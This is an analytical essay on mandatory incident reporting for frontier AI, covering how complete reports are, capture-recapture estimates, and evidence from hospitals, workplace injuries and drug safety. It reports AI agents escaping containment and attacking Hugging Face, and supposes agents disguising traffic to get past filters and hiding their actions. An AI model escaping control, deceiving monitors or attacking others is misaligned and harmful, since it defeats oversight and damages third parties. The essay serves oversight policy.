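# Mandatory incident reporting for frontier AI: how complete the reports are and what makes them complete

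## What incident reporting is and what complete data would mean

Incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a public authority, about events in which a technology did harm or could have. Nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and drug makers have long done this. A duty to report is new for general-purpose AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted one as of July 2025. An updated version (Wei and Heim, 2026) added California and South Korea. New York and Illinois had laws similar to California's by September 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

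An authority that receives no incident reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or nobody reported them. Cal OES, California's emergency services office, takes reports from developers and the public through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. If three months passed without a report, that could mean every developer kept its models under control. It could also mean that some AI agents escaped control and nobody noticed, or that somebody noticed but decided the law didn't cover it.

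In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has faced the same problem and that its own effort to address the problem has been extensive and transparent. Bonta's office says the company itself admitted to at least 80 losses of control, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If so, 80 is a minimum, because it includes only the cases OpenAI noticed or heard about from others. Nobody can work out from it how many more there were.

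### What counts, and what to divide by

Wei and Heim define an *incident* as an event that did harm or could have done harm. If an agent escapes its test environment and deletes a stranger's database, they would call that a harm event, but if it reaches the database and does nothing, that is a *near miss*. A *reportable incident* is an event that a law requires a firm to report, which is usually a much smaller class. The relevant firms are *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law defines them in its own way. California's SB 53 covers those that use more than 10^26 computing operations in training, as National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) explains.

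*Completeness* is the share of reportable incidents that firms report to the authority. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that a loss of control is reportable under SB 53 if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into another firm's servers without hurting anyone may therefore fall outside the duty, unless a separate clause on models that deceive their developer covers it. So reporting could be 100% complete even if the authority never learned of most of what went wrong.

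Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found something like this in data-breach law. Where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report cases in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key, though they may have complied fully with the law. In states that began requiring reports of these cases, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

Measuring completeness also requires deciding what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It could workably be counted as one incident or as hundreds, but a firm and an authority that choose differently will get different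 completeness figures from the same events.

Then there is *exposure*, the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred, such as the number of agent runs. If each incident produces one report, then:

reports received = completeness × incidents per unit of use × amount of use

If reports double from 10 to 20 in a year, use may have doubled while the systems stayed equally safe. The systems may instead have become twice as dangerous, or firms may have improved their reporting from 45% of incidents to 90%. An authority can't tell which happened from the count alone. It also needs to know, separately, how much the systems are used (exposure) and what share of incidents is reported (completeness).

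The meaning of completeness is clearest where reporting is mandatory. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Regulations require organisations to make mandatory reports, an agency or professional body invites voluntary ones, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs make citizen reports. One law can combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models but only encourages them to report those involving lesser models, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. A company blog post about an incident is not a report of any of these kinds, however long and candid it is.

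### Learning and accountability

Governments collect incident reports for two purposes. The first is learning what goes wrong so that others can prevent it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that even perfectly designed safety policy won't prevent every serious harm, so somebody has to study the harms that do occur. The second purpose is accountability, which means holding a firm responsible and making it correct or pay for what happened. Kesari found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice.

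Wei and Heim observe that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two purposes require conflicting designs. A pilot who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. The American aviation regulator therefore handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. This arrangement works well for learning but is much less useful for holding airlines to account.

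Learning from rare harms requires more complete reporting than learning from common faults. If a fault occurs 10,000 times and half the cases reach the authority, 5,000 reports are plenty to show the pattern, provided the missing half resembles the rest. But suppose a new kind of failure occurs three times in a year across the whole industry, and each case independently has a 50% chance of reaching the authority. There is a 50% chance that the authority will see at most one case, which is not enough to recognise a pattern, and a 12.5% chance that it will see none. At 90% completeness, the chance of seeing at most one falls to about 3%.

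An authority can also learn from near misses, which are much more common than incidents that cause harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is up to 300 near misses for every harm event. This is a good reason to collect near misses, but they may not make up for missing reports of harm. Nobody has shown that AI follows the hospital ratio, and mandatory regimes mostly cover severe harm, where each missing case matters most. There is also no reason to expect the missing cases to be a random sample. Wei and Heim note that a lack of confidentiality can change which kinds of incidents people report, as well as how many.

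### What a regime consists of

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power and dams to pesticides and healthcare, and describe any reporting system by seven design choices. The options in the table below are theirs, and the last column explains how each choice affects the data.

| Design choice | Options | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Whether reporters expect help or punishment |
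| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | How many people could tell the authority about the same event |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Which harms the count leaves out |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards, situations, near misses, harm events | Whether the authority hears before anyone gets hurt |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Whether silence breaks the law |
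| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | What a reporter risks, and whether anyone can follow up |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Whether others learn, and whether false reports come to light |

A hazard here is a flaw in a system, such as a hole in a test environment. It becomes a situation when something outside the system can reach it.

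The choice of who reports probably matters more than it seems. Dolbeer (2015), whom Wei and Heim cite, estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the American aviation regulator. One central system supplies most of those reports, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff alone account for 7%. Copying a design that works does not guarantee participation. The railway regulator modelled its close-call system on aviation's and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. The framework is more useful for checking a reporting system's design than for dictating it. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and all their cases are American.

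### The reporting chain

An incident inside an AI company goes through several steps before an official receives a report of it, and it can be lost at any of them.

An incident can be reported only if somebody notices it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that by OpenAI's own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. No court has tested these allegations. A duty to report does not by itself make a firm look for incidents. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Automated monitoring has gaps too. Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people, not automated monitors, reported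 38.3% of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services, a figure that excludes incidents nobody caught.

Somebody then has to recognise the incident as reportable. An engineer might find, for example, that an agent disguised its network traffic to get past a filter. SB 53 covers deception that subverts the developer's controls only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether the agent deceived anyone or whether the risk was materially higher, and neither is likely to have read the statute.

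News of the incident has to reach whoever files reports for the firm. If the engineer logs the episode as a bug, patches the filter and moves on, the compliance team never hears of it, even though nobody has hidden anything. Wei and Heim cite evidence that employees' fear of reprisal also affects reporting inside the organisation when a government mandate requires reports with names attached.

Finally, the firm has to file the report. By this stage, the people involved know what happened and that the law applies. Their lawyers may still worry that the report will be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and the deadline may pass while they argue. Wei and Heim list legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the top reasons that individuals and companies give for not reporting.

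Completeness is the product of these steps. To take invented but not outlandish figures, suppose that firms notice 80% of reportable incidents, recognise 70% of those as reportable, pass 90% of those up and file 90% of those:

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.45

So 45% of reportable incidents reach the authority, although no single step loses more than 30%. Each percentage applies only to the incidents that survived the step before, so a partial check can mislead. An auditor who compares the compliance team's files with the authority's records would find 90% agreement and might conclude that reporting is nearly complete. Perfecting the last two steps would raise the total only to 56%. To reach 90% overall with four equally good steps, each step would have to pass on more than 97% of the incidents that reach it.

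Reports from outsiders bypass the chain, which is a strong argument for accepting them. If outsiders independently reported 30% of incidents, completeness in this example would rise from 45% to 62%. The gain would be smaller if outsiders mostly see the conspicuous events that firms already report, and larger if they see what firms miss, as Hugging Face apparently did.

The same arithmetic helps the authority interpret its empty portal. At 45% completeness, two reportable incidents would produce no reports about 30% of the time. That chance would be higher if both incidents were likely to be missed for the same reason.

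### Late reports and misleading ones

A filed report counts towards completeness even if it is late or inaccurate, so timeliness and accuracy need separate measures. If 80% of the reports in the example came on time and 80% of those were accurate, the authority would have timely, accurate reports on 29% of reportable incidents.

OpenAI and other AI firms have often told the public about agent breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Legal deadlines do not entirely fix this, because the time limit tends to start some time after the incident. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery, so a firm that discovers an incident a year after it happened and files within two weeks is on time. An authority should record the dates of the event, its discovery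 and the filing. It should also expect incident counts for recent months to be too low, since some reports have yet to arrive.

Companies may give regulators inaccurate information, as some car manufacturers have. When the American road safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, they denied that defects existed, gave misleading and confusing answers, or denied that the defects concerned safety, according to Pecht and colleagues (2005), cited by Wei and Heim. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. Most inaccurate reports probably have more innocent causes. For example, an engineer writing two days after an agent breakout may not yet know what the agent did.

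Speed and accuracy therefore conflict, and Wei and Heim suggest reporting severe incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and amendments as the investigation proceeds. SB 53 permits amended reports. The authority then has to link each amendment to the original notice, because counting them separately would inflate the number of incidents. It also has to read the amendments, or the firm's first guess at the cause will stay on the record.

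## How to measure the share of incidents that is missing

To measure how complete its reports are, an authority needs to know how many reportable incidents occurred, but nobody has a full list. It can estimate the number by comparing its reports with a fuller record, searching a random sample of company records, or using the overlap between two incomplete lists.

### Comparing reports with a fuller record

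Sometimes another body keeps a more complete record for its own purposes. Health authorities track acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs in children, because polio can cause it. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* reports that in the Marches region of Italy, routine telephone surveillance found 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children, while hospital discharge records showed 2.72, about five times as many. Even without the hospital records, officials could have suspected a gap, because the World Health Organization's detection target is one case per 100,000 children. AI has no such benchmark, because nobody knows how many losses of control to expect from a million agent runs.

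Public incident databases are the closest thing AI has to a second record, and they rely mostly on news reports. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that news outlets favour incidents that are novel, emotive or fatal. The databases therefore probably miss many technical failures that killed nobody.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars, which are due within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never showed more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers sorted the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about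 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also covers crashes outside California. Even so, an authority could have a report on every incident in such a database and still lack reports on most of the incidents that occurred.

The two records also have to cover the same kind of event. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked 1,901 AI incidents against companies' filings with the American securities regulator. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents themselves, or 1.7%. This figure doesn't measure how complete the reporting was, because securities law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and they had no specific duty to report most of these incidents.

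### Searching a random sample of records

An authority can also draw a random sample of a firm's records, such as logs of agent runs, have reviewers look for reportable incidents, and then check how many of those the firm had already reported. If the reviewers find 20 incidents and the firm had reported 9 of them, estimated completeness is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 66%.

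This method tests the whole reporting chain because the sample can include incidents that nobody at the firm noticed, provided they left a trace in the logs. But incidents are rare. If one run in 100,000 contains a reportable incident, reviewers have to search about two million runs to find 20. They can save work by sampling suspicious runs more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. Company records also show how much the systems are used, which is the denominator needed to calculate incident rates. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with the companies that deploy AI to obtain their audit data, as the most direct way to get these figures.

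### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

*Capture–recapture* estimates a total without a complete record or a random sample of logs. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If 60% of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of all the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to lists of patients.

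Suppose the authority holds reports of 30 AI incidents in a year, outside researchers have found 20, and 12 are on both lists. The authority then holds 12 of the researchers' 20 incidents, or 60%. If the researchers' list is a fair sample of all reportable incidents, the authority holds about 60% of those too, so the total is about 50.

This simple calculation is biased when the numbers are small. *Hepatitis A surveillance* therefore uses a version known as Chapman's formula. With *a* incidents on the authority's list, *b* on the researchers' list and *m* on both, the estimated total *N* is:

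N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

N = (31 × 21) / 13 − 1 ≈ 49

The variance measures how far chance could move the estimate:

variance = (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

variance = (31 × 21 × 18 × 8) / (13² × 14) ≈ 39.6

The standard error is the square root of 39.6, or about 6.3. The estimated total of 49, plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error, gives a rough 95% range of 37 to 61 incidents. The two lists already contain 38 distinct incidents (30 + 20 − 12), so the true total must be at least 38. About 11 more incidents are probably on neither list.

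The authority's completeness is then 30 divided by 49, or about 61%. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses the same division to calculate the share of infections that reaches the national system. Across the range of possible totals, completeness could be from 49% to 79%. That range is wide, but if the method's assumptions hold, it would be enough to reject a claim that firms report nearly everything.

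The estimate becomes much less useful when the lists barely overlap. With 2 shared incidents instead of 12, the formula gives a total of 216 and a range from the 48 known incidents to about 400. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* had the same problem. Its three registers overlapped little, so its range was wide.

### What has to be true of the lists

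*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* checks six conditions before using the method on two medical databases. Both databases must contain only real cases under the same definition, and they must cover the same period and place. The population must be closed, meaning that nobody joins or leaves it. Each case must have the same chance of being recorded. Researchers must match cases correctly between the databases, and the databases must be independent, meaning that being in one does not change a case's chance of being in the other.

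For AI, researchers will collect near misses and other events that the law doesn't cover. The authority has to remove these before it compares the lists, so that every list uses the same definition of an incident. Otherwise the estimate will include incidents that nobody had to report.

Matching is also hard because two accounts of one incident may give different dates or leave out the name of the model. To combine three public databases, Allmendinger and colleagues grouped records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other, then had a language model decide which described the same incident. They told it to keep records apart when unsure, since losing an incident through a wrong merge is worse than leaving a duplicate. That is sensible for a catalogue, but in capture–recapture every missed match lowers the estimated completeness. If the authority overlooked 2 of the 12 matches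 in the example, the estimated total would rise from 49 to 58 and completeness would fall from 61% to 52%. It would be better to publish results under both a strict and a loose matching rule.

### Why publicity makes reporting look more complete

Independence between the two lists is the condition most likely to fail for AI incidents. When the news covers an AI agent's escape from containment, outside researchers add the incident to their list. The developer has a strong reason to report it too, because it knows the authority has read the story. Publicized incidents therefore tend to appear on both lists, while quiet ones tend to appear on neither. This increases the overlap between the lists and leads the authority to underestimate the share of incidents it is missing.

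The error can be large. Suppose there were 60 reportable incidents, 20 publicised and 40 not. The authority and the researchers each learn of 90% of the publicised incidents. Of the others, the authority learns of 30% and the researchers 5%. The authority then has 30 incidents and the researchers 20, as before, but about 17 are now on both lists. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 35, which implies that the authority's list is 85% complete when it is actually 50% complete.

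Incidents can also pass directly from one list to the other, when researchers copy them from the authority's published reports or the authority opens a file after reading the researchers' database. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured". They don't help estimate how many incidents both lists missed. If 5 of the 12 shared incidents in the original example were on the researchers' list only because the authority had published them, the researchers found 15 on their own, 7 of which the authority also had. The estimated total becomes 61, and estimated completeness falls from 61% to 49%.

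Dependence can also make reporting look less complete than it is. If researchers deliberately look for incidents that firms have not disclosed, the overlap will be too small. For AI, I expect publicity to have the stronger effect in most cases, but an authority should ask how the researchers work before assuming this.

A third list lets statisticians model some of the dependence between lists, but the estimate may still vary widely with the model they choose. Jones and colleagues estimated the number of problem drug users in England from treatment, arrest and probation lists that together held 192,551 people. Several models fitted the data perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The conventional rule for choosing a model led to the estimate of 927,000, which was more than three times the published estimate and which experts considered infeasible. To choose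 well, statisticians need to know how people move between the lists, such as how often the police refer them to treatment.

Sometimes no statistical model can estimate the share of incidents that is missing. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, abandoned a planned capture–recapture estimate because the corpus had already incorporated the two lists meant to check it. An AI authority could easily make the same mistake by merging every source into one database. Before it publishes anything, it should record who found each incident first, and when.

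Studies often fail to check the assumption of independence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* tabulates which assumptions earlier studies verified. Among its entries on hantavirus, mucormycosis, meningococcal infection and malaria deaths, it records a check of independence only for the malaria study.

A more careful application concerns deaths at sea, which, like serious AI incidents, are hard to observe from outside. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) sorted the sources for 1,562 deadly incidents into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. They expected the lists to be dependent, since journalists may draw on government press releases, so their model allows for this. They estimate that the records include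 53% to 72% of deadly incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths, because larger incidents were more likely to be recorded. However, one team compiled all the sources and may not have noted every one that covered an incident.

### What an absence of reports can rule out

Capture–recapture requires recorded incidents. There may be none for the rarest and most serious harms, but the authority can still calculate how common those harms could be.

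Suppose firms complete 10 million agent runs and report no serious incidents. If they report every serious incident that occurs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 10 million. At any higher rate, the chance of receiving no reports would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

When reporting is incomplete, each run is less likely to produce a report, so the same silence rules out less:

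upper bound = 3 / (number of runs × completeness)

At 25% completeness, the bound rises to 12 in 10 million. The table also shows the chance that an authority receives no report of any of three serious incidents, assuming each is equally likely to be reported, independently of the others.

| Completeness | Upper bound per 10 million runs, given no reports | Chance that three incidents all go unreported |
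|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| 61% | 4.9 | 6% |
| 45% | 6.7 | 17% |
| 25% | 12 | 42% |

If 45% of serious incidents are reported, and each is reported independently of the others, the chance that the authority hears about none of three incidents is about 17%. If a shared cause, such as a blind spot in monitoring software that the firms all use, meant that they reported either all three or none, the chance would be 55%.

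Even a rate within these bounds could mean many serious incidents, since firms may run agents on an enormous scale. Over a billion runs, a rate of 12 in 10 million would mean 1,200 serious incidents. The bound also averages over all runs. We can learn little about the danger of an agent that is testing cyberattacks from ten million customer-service conversations, so the authority should calculate separate bounds for different uses.

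With no serious incidents on file, the authority also has to estimate completeness from more common, milder ones. The evidence from the Mediterranean suggests that this would understate how completely serious incidents are reported. But a serious AI incident may be harder to detect than a large shipwreck, because an agent may hide what it did, and a firm has more to lose by reporting a serious incident than a mild one. Trying several completeness figures, including low ones, would be safer.

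### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of reports can rise because of more harm per use, more use or better reporting, and a rough estimate of completeness may not be enough to tell which. If reports double from 10 to 20 and completeness was between 45% and 90% each year, the true number of incidents could have stayed at about 22 or risen from about 11 to 44. If the number of agent runs also doubled, the rate per run may have halved or doubled. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes similar bounds, which widen as the unreported share grows.

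Changes in public attention and monitoring can also affect incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that media interest inflates incident counts just as AI use grows, while incidents that have become routine may get less coverage. Companies' published figures partly reflect how much they invest in detection, so a developer that improves its monitoring can appear to have become more dangerous.

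In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate harm from exposure. An analyst defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods and compares how fast each grew. If exposure grew faster than harm, harm per unit of exposure has fallen. The analyst classifies this trend as "mitigating", even though total harm may still be rising. If the estimates are too uncertain, the analyst leaves the trend unclassified.

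Their main example is chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025. But they estimate that conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm only tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by about two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, they give a 59% probability that the trend is mitigating and a 10% probability that both use and harm per use are growing.

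Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harm illustrates why the denominator matters, but it is weak evidence that chatbots became safer. They multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesirable responses, which they derived from OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations and applied to every company's chatbots. The improvement per conversation therefore largely reflects OpenAI's test results.

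Self-driving cars have a better denominator because California requires companies to report the miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. They conclude that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than greater danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in safety per mile. Nobody counts deepfake use, so for deepfakes they relied on how many people had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That measures interest in the tools better than it measures how many deepfakes people make. Frontier developers could supply a measure much closer to miles driven, since they can count their own agent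 runs.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If firms report 45% of incidents every year, twice as many reports means twice as many incidents. But a new reporting law is meant to change that percentage. In its first years, reports may rise because firms are learning to comply. An authority therefore needs to estimate completeness each year, with the same definitions and matching rules, before it treats the rise as a change in safety.

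## How much goes unreported in medicine, workplaces and shipping

Duties to report AI incidents are too new to have much of a record, but older reporting duties have one. Auditors and researchers have compared reports from hospitals, employers and doctors with medical records and insurance claims, and have usually found at least half the cases missing. The cases go missing at different steps of the reporting process. Hospital staff often don't recognise harm as something to report, while employers fail to report amputations that they can hardly have overlooked.

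### Harm that hospital staff do not recognise as reportable

The most informative measurements come from the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the American health department, which looked for harm in patients' records instead of relying on hospitals to report it. The office drew a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, and doctors then reviewed the 420 cases they flagged. The doctors found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. They classed 128 as serious, for example because the patient died or had to stay longer in hospital. The other 174 needed treatment but did no lasting harm.

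*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) found that hospitals' own reporting systems had recorded 14% of patient harm events (40 of the 293 for which hospitals answered). The true share may be somewhat higher, because investigators asked about the events two years later, and some hospitals may have failed to find old records or withheld them for fear of liability.

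Hospital administrators explained why staff had not reported the rest. In 62% of all events, they thought staff had not seen anything reportable, often because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually report but had not reported this time. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection can develop over days in someone already ill. Even if staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the share recorded would have risen from 14% to only 38%.

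These were the hospitals' internal systems. The duty to report to a state authority was much narrower, and only 25 states and the District of Columbia collected such reports in 2008. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) compared the same 293 events with each state's rules. The rules required hospitals to report 35 of them, and hospitals had reported 3.

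Completeness was therefore about 9%. With so few events, the 95% range is roughly 3% to 22%, even if we treat the events as independent. States learned of only about 1% of all the harm in the sample, because the law covered just 12% of events and hospitals didn't report most of those. Pennsylvania, which required hospitals to report harm of any severity, accounted for 22 of the 35 reportable events and all three reports. Hospitals in the other states reported none of their 13.

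The office's figures also show where the cases went missing. Hospitals' internal systems held 4 of the 35 events, and hospitals passed 3 of those 4 on to the state:

4/35 × 3/4 = 3/35

Hospitals had recorded only 11% of the reportable events. A state inspector who checked only the hospitals' own files would have found that three out of four recorded cases had reached the state, and would have missed the events that hospitals never recorded.

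The HHS Office of Inspector General concludes that hospitals mostly fail to identify events and seldom conceal those they know about. Failing to identify an event can mean not noticing the harm, or noticing it but not recognizing it as an incident. Staff had often noticed that something was wrong with the patient, since some of the unreported events required life-sustaining treatment. They treated the condition without thinking of it as an incident, much as an engineer might patch a filter and move on. Staff in this position need to know what counts as an incident. Better monitoring would not fix the problem, because they already know what happened.

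### Whether hospitals have improved

The same office repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals' systems missed about half of the harm events. The survey responses covered 266 events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had failed to record 49% of them, and the office could not tell whether they had recorded another 16%, so the share recorded was between 35% and 51%.

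The office says the figures suggest a large improvement on 14%, but the later study asked about incident reporting "or other surveillance systems". Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the events that hospitals recorded. In the earlier study, administrators said they used such reviews alongside incident reporting. Part of the apparent improvement therefore probably comes from counting more ways of finding harm. If so, it may still be good news for patients, but it is weaker evidence that staff have become better at reporting.

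The main difficulty was still recognizing harm. Fierce Healthcare reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, hospitals said only 8% of the events they missed should have been in their systems. By their own definitions, then, their records were much more complete than the office thought. Several hospitals asked staff to disclose only harm that led to serious injury or death.

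Even when hospitals recorded an event, they did not always report it to the authorities. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to a state or to the federal Medicare programme. They had reported 5 of the 15, or a third, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 15% to 58%. The office counted "don't know" answers as not reported, so it may have missed some reports.

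Confusion about the criteria probably explains some of these losses. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the office's doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Other hospitals couldn't establish whether anyone had filed a report. Money didn't solve the problem either. Medicare can cut payments to hospitals that fail to report certain infections, and yet hospitals reported only 4 of the 9 events that its rules covered. They reported 1 of the 8 that states required. (Two events fell under both sets of rules.)

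The 9% and the 33% are not comparable because the later figure, 33%, leaves out everything that hospitals never recorded. If reportable events entered hospitals' systems at the same rate as other harm, between 35% and 51%, overall completeness would be one third of that rate, or about 12% to 17%. That is higher than the 9% from ten years earlier, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

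### Injuries that employers know about

An employer does not need a doctor to review the records to know that a machine has cut off a worker's finger. If employers still fail to report such injuries, the cases must be getting lost after the employer learns of them.

Until January 2015, American employers had to report a work accident to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) only if it killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital. Since then they have also had to report every hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. They must report deaths within eight hours. OSHA received 10,388 reports of severe injuries in the first year, including 2,644 amputations.

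Michaels (2016), who headed OSHA at the time, estimated in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* that employers had failed to report 50% or more of severe injuries. The audit *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2018) lists three grounds for the estimate. Claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, included injuries OSHA did not know about. Employers expected few consequences for not reporting, and many small and mid-sized firms did not know the rule existed.

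Of the three grounds for the 50% estimate, only the insurance claims measure how much goes unreported. The other two explain why employers might not report. According to National Law Review, most first-year reports came from large employers, and OSHA inferred from this that smaller firms were unaware of the rule. That is plausible, but large employers would also file more reports because they have more workers. The estimate is best read as an informed guess, even though the audit's headline presents it as a finding.

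A firmer number comes from Massachusetts, where the state health department looked for amputations in workers' compensation data and checked whether employers had reported them to OSHA. Employers had reported 38 of the 120 most serious cases, or 32% (about 24% to 40%, allowing for chance). Workers' compensation data makes a good comparison because injured workers can lose money by not filing a claim, whether or not their employer reports the injury to OSHA. AI has no close equivalent, although customers' claims for damages or refunds might reveal some incidents that developers don't report.

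Employers in other states may report more of their injuries. The auditors surveyed the 26 states that run their own workplace safety programmes, and nine replied. One estimated that fewer than 25% of injuries go unreported, and another estimated about 50%. The auditors found no comparable study of deaths, so we can't assume that employers report half of those too. Some OSHA officials work with medical examiners to check that they hear about fatal cases.

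Some workplace injuries never enter the employer's own records. Between 2009 and 2012, OSHA inspected employers' injury records and found violations at close to half of the facilities. From interviews with employees, it identified fear of reprisal and company disciplinary programmes as the most important reasons for under-reporting. A company may then have no record to send, even though the worker and several colleagues know what happened.

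Much underreporting is also simply failure to file. American employers above certain thresholds must submit a summary of their injury and illness data, which requires no quick judgement about a particular accident. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that employers submitted summaries for 35% of the establishments covered in 2016, 42% in 2017 and 46% in 2018.

The number of establishments that submitted data rose by a third in those two years, from 159,000 to 212,000, while the number that had to submit grew by less than 2%. Better compliance could therefore have raised the injury totals steeply even if workplaces were no more dangerous than before.

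### What doctors report voluntarily about drugs

An often-quoted estimate is that 94% of drug side effects go unreported. This is the median across 37 studies from 12 countries in Hazell and Shakir's systematic review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). Each study looked for reactions intensively, for example by following patients in a hospital or a general practice, and then checked how many had reached the local, regional or national reporting system. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%.

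These are spontaneous reporting systems, which depend largely on a doctor deciding that a reaction is worth reporting. A doctor may see little point in reporting that a well-known drug has caused a well-known rash, so the 94% doesn't mean that authorities lack 94% of the useful information.

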